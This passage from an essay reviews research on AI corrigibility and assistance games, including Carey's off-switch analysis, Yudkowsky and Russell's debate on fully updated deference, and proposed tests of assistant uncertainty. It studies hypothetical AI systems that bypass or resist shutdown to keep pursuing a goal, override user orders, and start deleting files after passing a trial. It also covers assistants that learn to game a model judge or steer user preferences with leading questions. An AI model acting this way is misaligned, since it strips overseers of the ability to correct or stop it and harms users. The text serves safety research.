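In one case in ten, however, a programmer has made a sign error, and the system uses 2 + 52θ. The risky action then appears to be worth either 2 or 54, both better than 1. The system's initial uncertainty about θ was correct, but no recommendation can change its choice, because it can only attribute a recommendation of the safe action to human error. In 5 per cent of cases, the formula is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those cases outweighs all the gains in the others. Even with the best human strategy, the average result is a loss of about 1.

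Adding an off switch doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it, because the same formula ranks the risky action above being off. Carey also considers a system whose programmers have hard-coded obedience to shutdown. The human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system ignores this, which yields 0.9 on average. But the system may bypass the switch if it can find a way. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes even a system that works properly switch itself off. A reward exactly equal to what the system expects to lose by shutting down works if bypassing the switch would slightly reduce its expected reward, but fails if bypassing would slightly increase it.

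The earlier proofs that an uncertain assistant defers to the human assume that its belief about the human's goal is correct, so they do not apply when that belief is wrong. Carey argues that a shutdown mechanism should not depend on this assumption, since people need the mechanism most when something else has gone wrong. He recommends a small module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. A program that blocks destructive commands until the user approves them follows the same principle.

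Smaller errors can have similar effects. Milli and colleagues show that an assistant will never follow an order, even the first one, if no goal in its model makes the ordered action the best choice. Suppose an agent scores keeping, archiving and deleting a file as −1, 0 and 1, multiplied by a weight for how much the user wants tidiness. Deleting scores highest when the weight is positive, and keeping scores highest when it is negative. No weight makes archiving the single best choice, so the agent overrides a user who asks for it.

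The trial period that Milli and colleagues propose would also miss some errors of this kind. Carey describes a system that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one. For example, an agent might record both archiving and deleting as "removing", and delete whenever it decides to remove something. If the user only archives reports during the trial, the agent predicts every "removal" correctly, passes, and then starts deleting reports.

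*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) suggests that training could create such blind spots. An agent that modifies itself to do well on a narrow measure may lose concepts it doesn't need for that measure, such as consent. It would then treat corrections about consent as noise or isolated exceptions. This is a theoretical possibility, and the paper does not claim to have observed it in deployed systems.

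### When the assistant has learned all it can

An assistant can also become less deferential when nothing is wrong. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the assistant obeyed less as it learned more about the human's goal, until it followed only the orders that were right. This is harmless if the assistant's model of the human is correct. Similarly, an assistant that knows its user well should ask fewer questions.

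Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks this approach would be disastrous with an incorrect model. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains his objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, and includes an exchange between him and Russell, who founded CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. In its main example, an AI considers it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch, so the AI can now rule out blue paperclips.

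Suppose achieving the right goal is worth 1 and achieving either of the others is worth 0. If the AI guesses between the remaining two, it expects 0.5. If it lets itself be switched off, people will pursue their own goal, which the AI might expect to yield 0.8. This is the usual argument for deference. But the AI could instead resist being switched off, keep watching until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue it, for an expected value of nearly 1. An AI that foresees this has a reason to protect itself from the switch now.

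All these figures are the AI's own estimates. If people want neither paperclips nor staples, the plan it values at nearly 1 may be worthless or very harmful to them.

Russell replies that the example works only if the designers gave every other goal a probability of zero, which they should never do. He says an AI with a broad starting belief would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If that belief excluded people's true goal but included one that gave them 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, they would probably still be far better off than on their own. He also applies the off-switch argument to the plan of watching and waiting. If watching is certain to be harmless, people have no reason to object, and if it isn't, the AI should announce the plan and let people stop it.

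Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth the effort of collecting it, which can happen before the AI is certain. He expects any learning rule people can write today to end up far from what they value. He accepts that an AI with a perfect rule would do what people wanted. But people still could not switch that AI off or edit the rule, so they would have no protection if the rule turned out to be imperfect.

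*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nobody can correct. That seems right, and it makes Russell's 99.9 per cent reply less reassuring. He assumes that a small error in the model causes a small loss, but an assistant whose model lacks one relevant feature can do worse than one that simply obeys. Yudkowsky predicts that the result will be far from human values, but the argument about deference does not establish this.

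Deference might also last because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, people may know facts the assistant lacks, even if it understands their goals perfectly. A user who has just heard that an auditor wants last year's reports has a good reason to stop the deletion. An assistant that takes this possibility seriously should keep listening as long as users can learn things before it does.

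The severity of the failures is also disputed. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds. When the human rejects one plan and orders a shutdown, the assistant stays on because it may have a better plan to propose. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", removes this incentive. The assistant also defers less if the human can make mistakes or if giving feedback takes effort. Yet in most of these failures, the assistant drops the rejected plan and pauses or acts cautiously, which might be enough to avoid a catastrophe. One commenter on the post objects that the user can correct the assistant's beliefs about its objective, which the commenter calls "object-level corrigibility", but not how the assistant forms those beliefs.

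Some researchers therefore try to produce deference without relying on uncertainty. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives deference its own term in the agent's objective, separate from the task reward, and ranks the terms so that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, notes that a partly trained AI can usually achieve its current goal better if nobody changes that goal, and looks for goals that remove the incentive to prevent such changes. Both approaches aim to protect people's ability to correct the reward, which clarifying questions alone do not do.

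### Questions that please a judge

Training with a user simulator and a model judge has the same limits. The judge's score is a proxy for what real users want, and it doesn't change with their reactions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people check their simulator and judge, the human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the judge about an answer's quality in 41 of 57. That may be good enough for comparing methods, which is what the researchers used the simulator and judge for. Using the judge's score as a training reward is riskier, because training makes responses the judge overrates more common.

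Suppose questions beginning "Just to make sure I get this right" look considerate to a judge but waste the user's time. If such a question is worth −0.1 to the user and the judge scores it at 0.1, training will teach the assistant to ask it. Something like this may explain why it backfired when Deng and colleagues rewarded questions that a language model rated as good.

An error in the judge could also work like Carey's sign error. If the judge measured engagement partly by how much the user writes, a simulated user who explained at length why the assistant's questions were useless would raise the assistant's score, and the assistant would learn to ask more of them.

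Russell describes the risk of a machine that changes what people want. An assistant could score well with real users by asking leading questions, such as "You just want last year's gone, right?", and then satisfying the preference it had suggested. Researchers can't observe this change in simulated users whose intent is fixed.

An assistant trained in this way may still be uncertain about requests. It might weigh the possible meanings of "old" very well and still have learned a mistaken idea of what counts as helping.

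### Tests that could tell the difference

If an assistant asks questions because it is uncertain about the request, it should ask more when a mistake would do more harm. It should ask less as it gets more evidence of what the user wants, as questions become more of a burden, and when the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards.

Researchers have tested the burden of questions most directly. The model that Berant and colleagues trained responded to a stated penalty for asking, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to the description of a busy user in *LHAW*. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared methods at different penalties, using a small Llama model. REVOIR scored best overall once the penalty for each clarification exceeded 0.008 points of answer quality, or 0.002 when the user could correct the answer. But the researchers picked the best settings for each method at each penalty, so the comparison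 shows that people can adjust REVOIR to a penalty, not that an assistant will detect one itself.

In a test of whether assistants rely on corrections, both REVOIR and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked fewer questions when the user could correct them. A related test is whether the assistant changes its behavior after a correction, as AssistanceZero did.

The evidence on the other two is partial. Under strong instructions to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 asked about most vague bug reports and few complete ones, so its questions depended on what the user had already said. But this compares different requests and doesn't follow one conversation as the user answers. The closest result on harm is from *LHAW*, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked more often when the missing detail was critical. None of the studies described so far kept the request the same and varied only how much damage a mistake would do.

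Passing one test is weak evidence that an assistant is uncertain about its objective, because it can learn a separate habit for each test. A test that varies two factors together is harder to pass by habit. For example, researchers could ask an agent to delete the old reports in four situations, where the folder holds either both kinds of report or only last year's, and deletion is either permanent or reversible.

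| Situation | Habit of asking about "old" | Habit of asking before permanent deletion | Weighs belief and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, permanent | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Both kinds, reversible | Asks | Acts | Acts |
| Only last year's, permanent | Asks | Asks | Acts |
| Only last year's, reversible | Asks | Acts | Acts |

The last column uses the values assumed earlier for the deletion example. An agent could still have learned a rule for exactly this combination, so the researchers should repeat the test with tasks and harms that were not in its training. The more of these new cases an assistant handles correctly, the less well habit explains its behavior.

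Testing whether an assistant doubts its reward requires a different experiment. Researchers could introduce a known error into a judge, for example by making it overrate polite but useless questions, and train an assistant on its scores. Users would then tell the assistant that these questions don't help them. An assistant that can learn only about requests might drop the question it had just asked but ask a similar one in the next task. An assistant that could doubt what its training had rewarded would ask fewer questions of that kind in later tasks, while still asking the ones that keep it from mistakes such as deleting the wrong reports.
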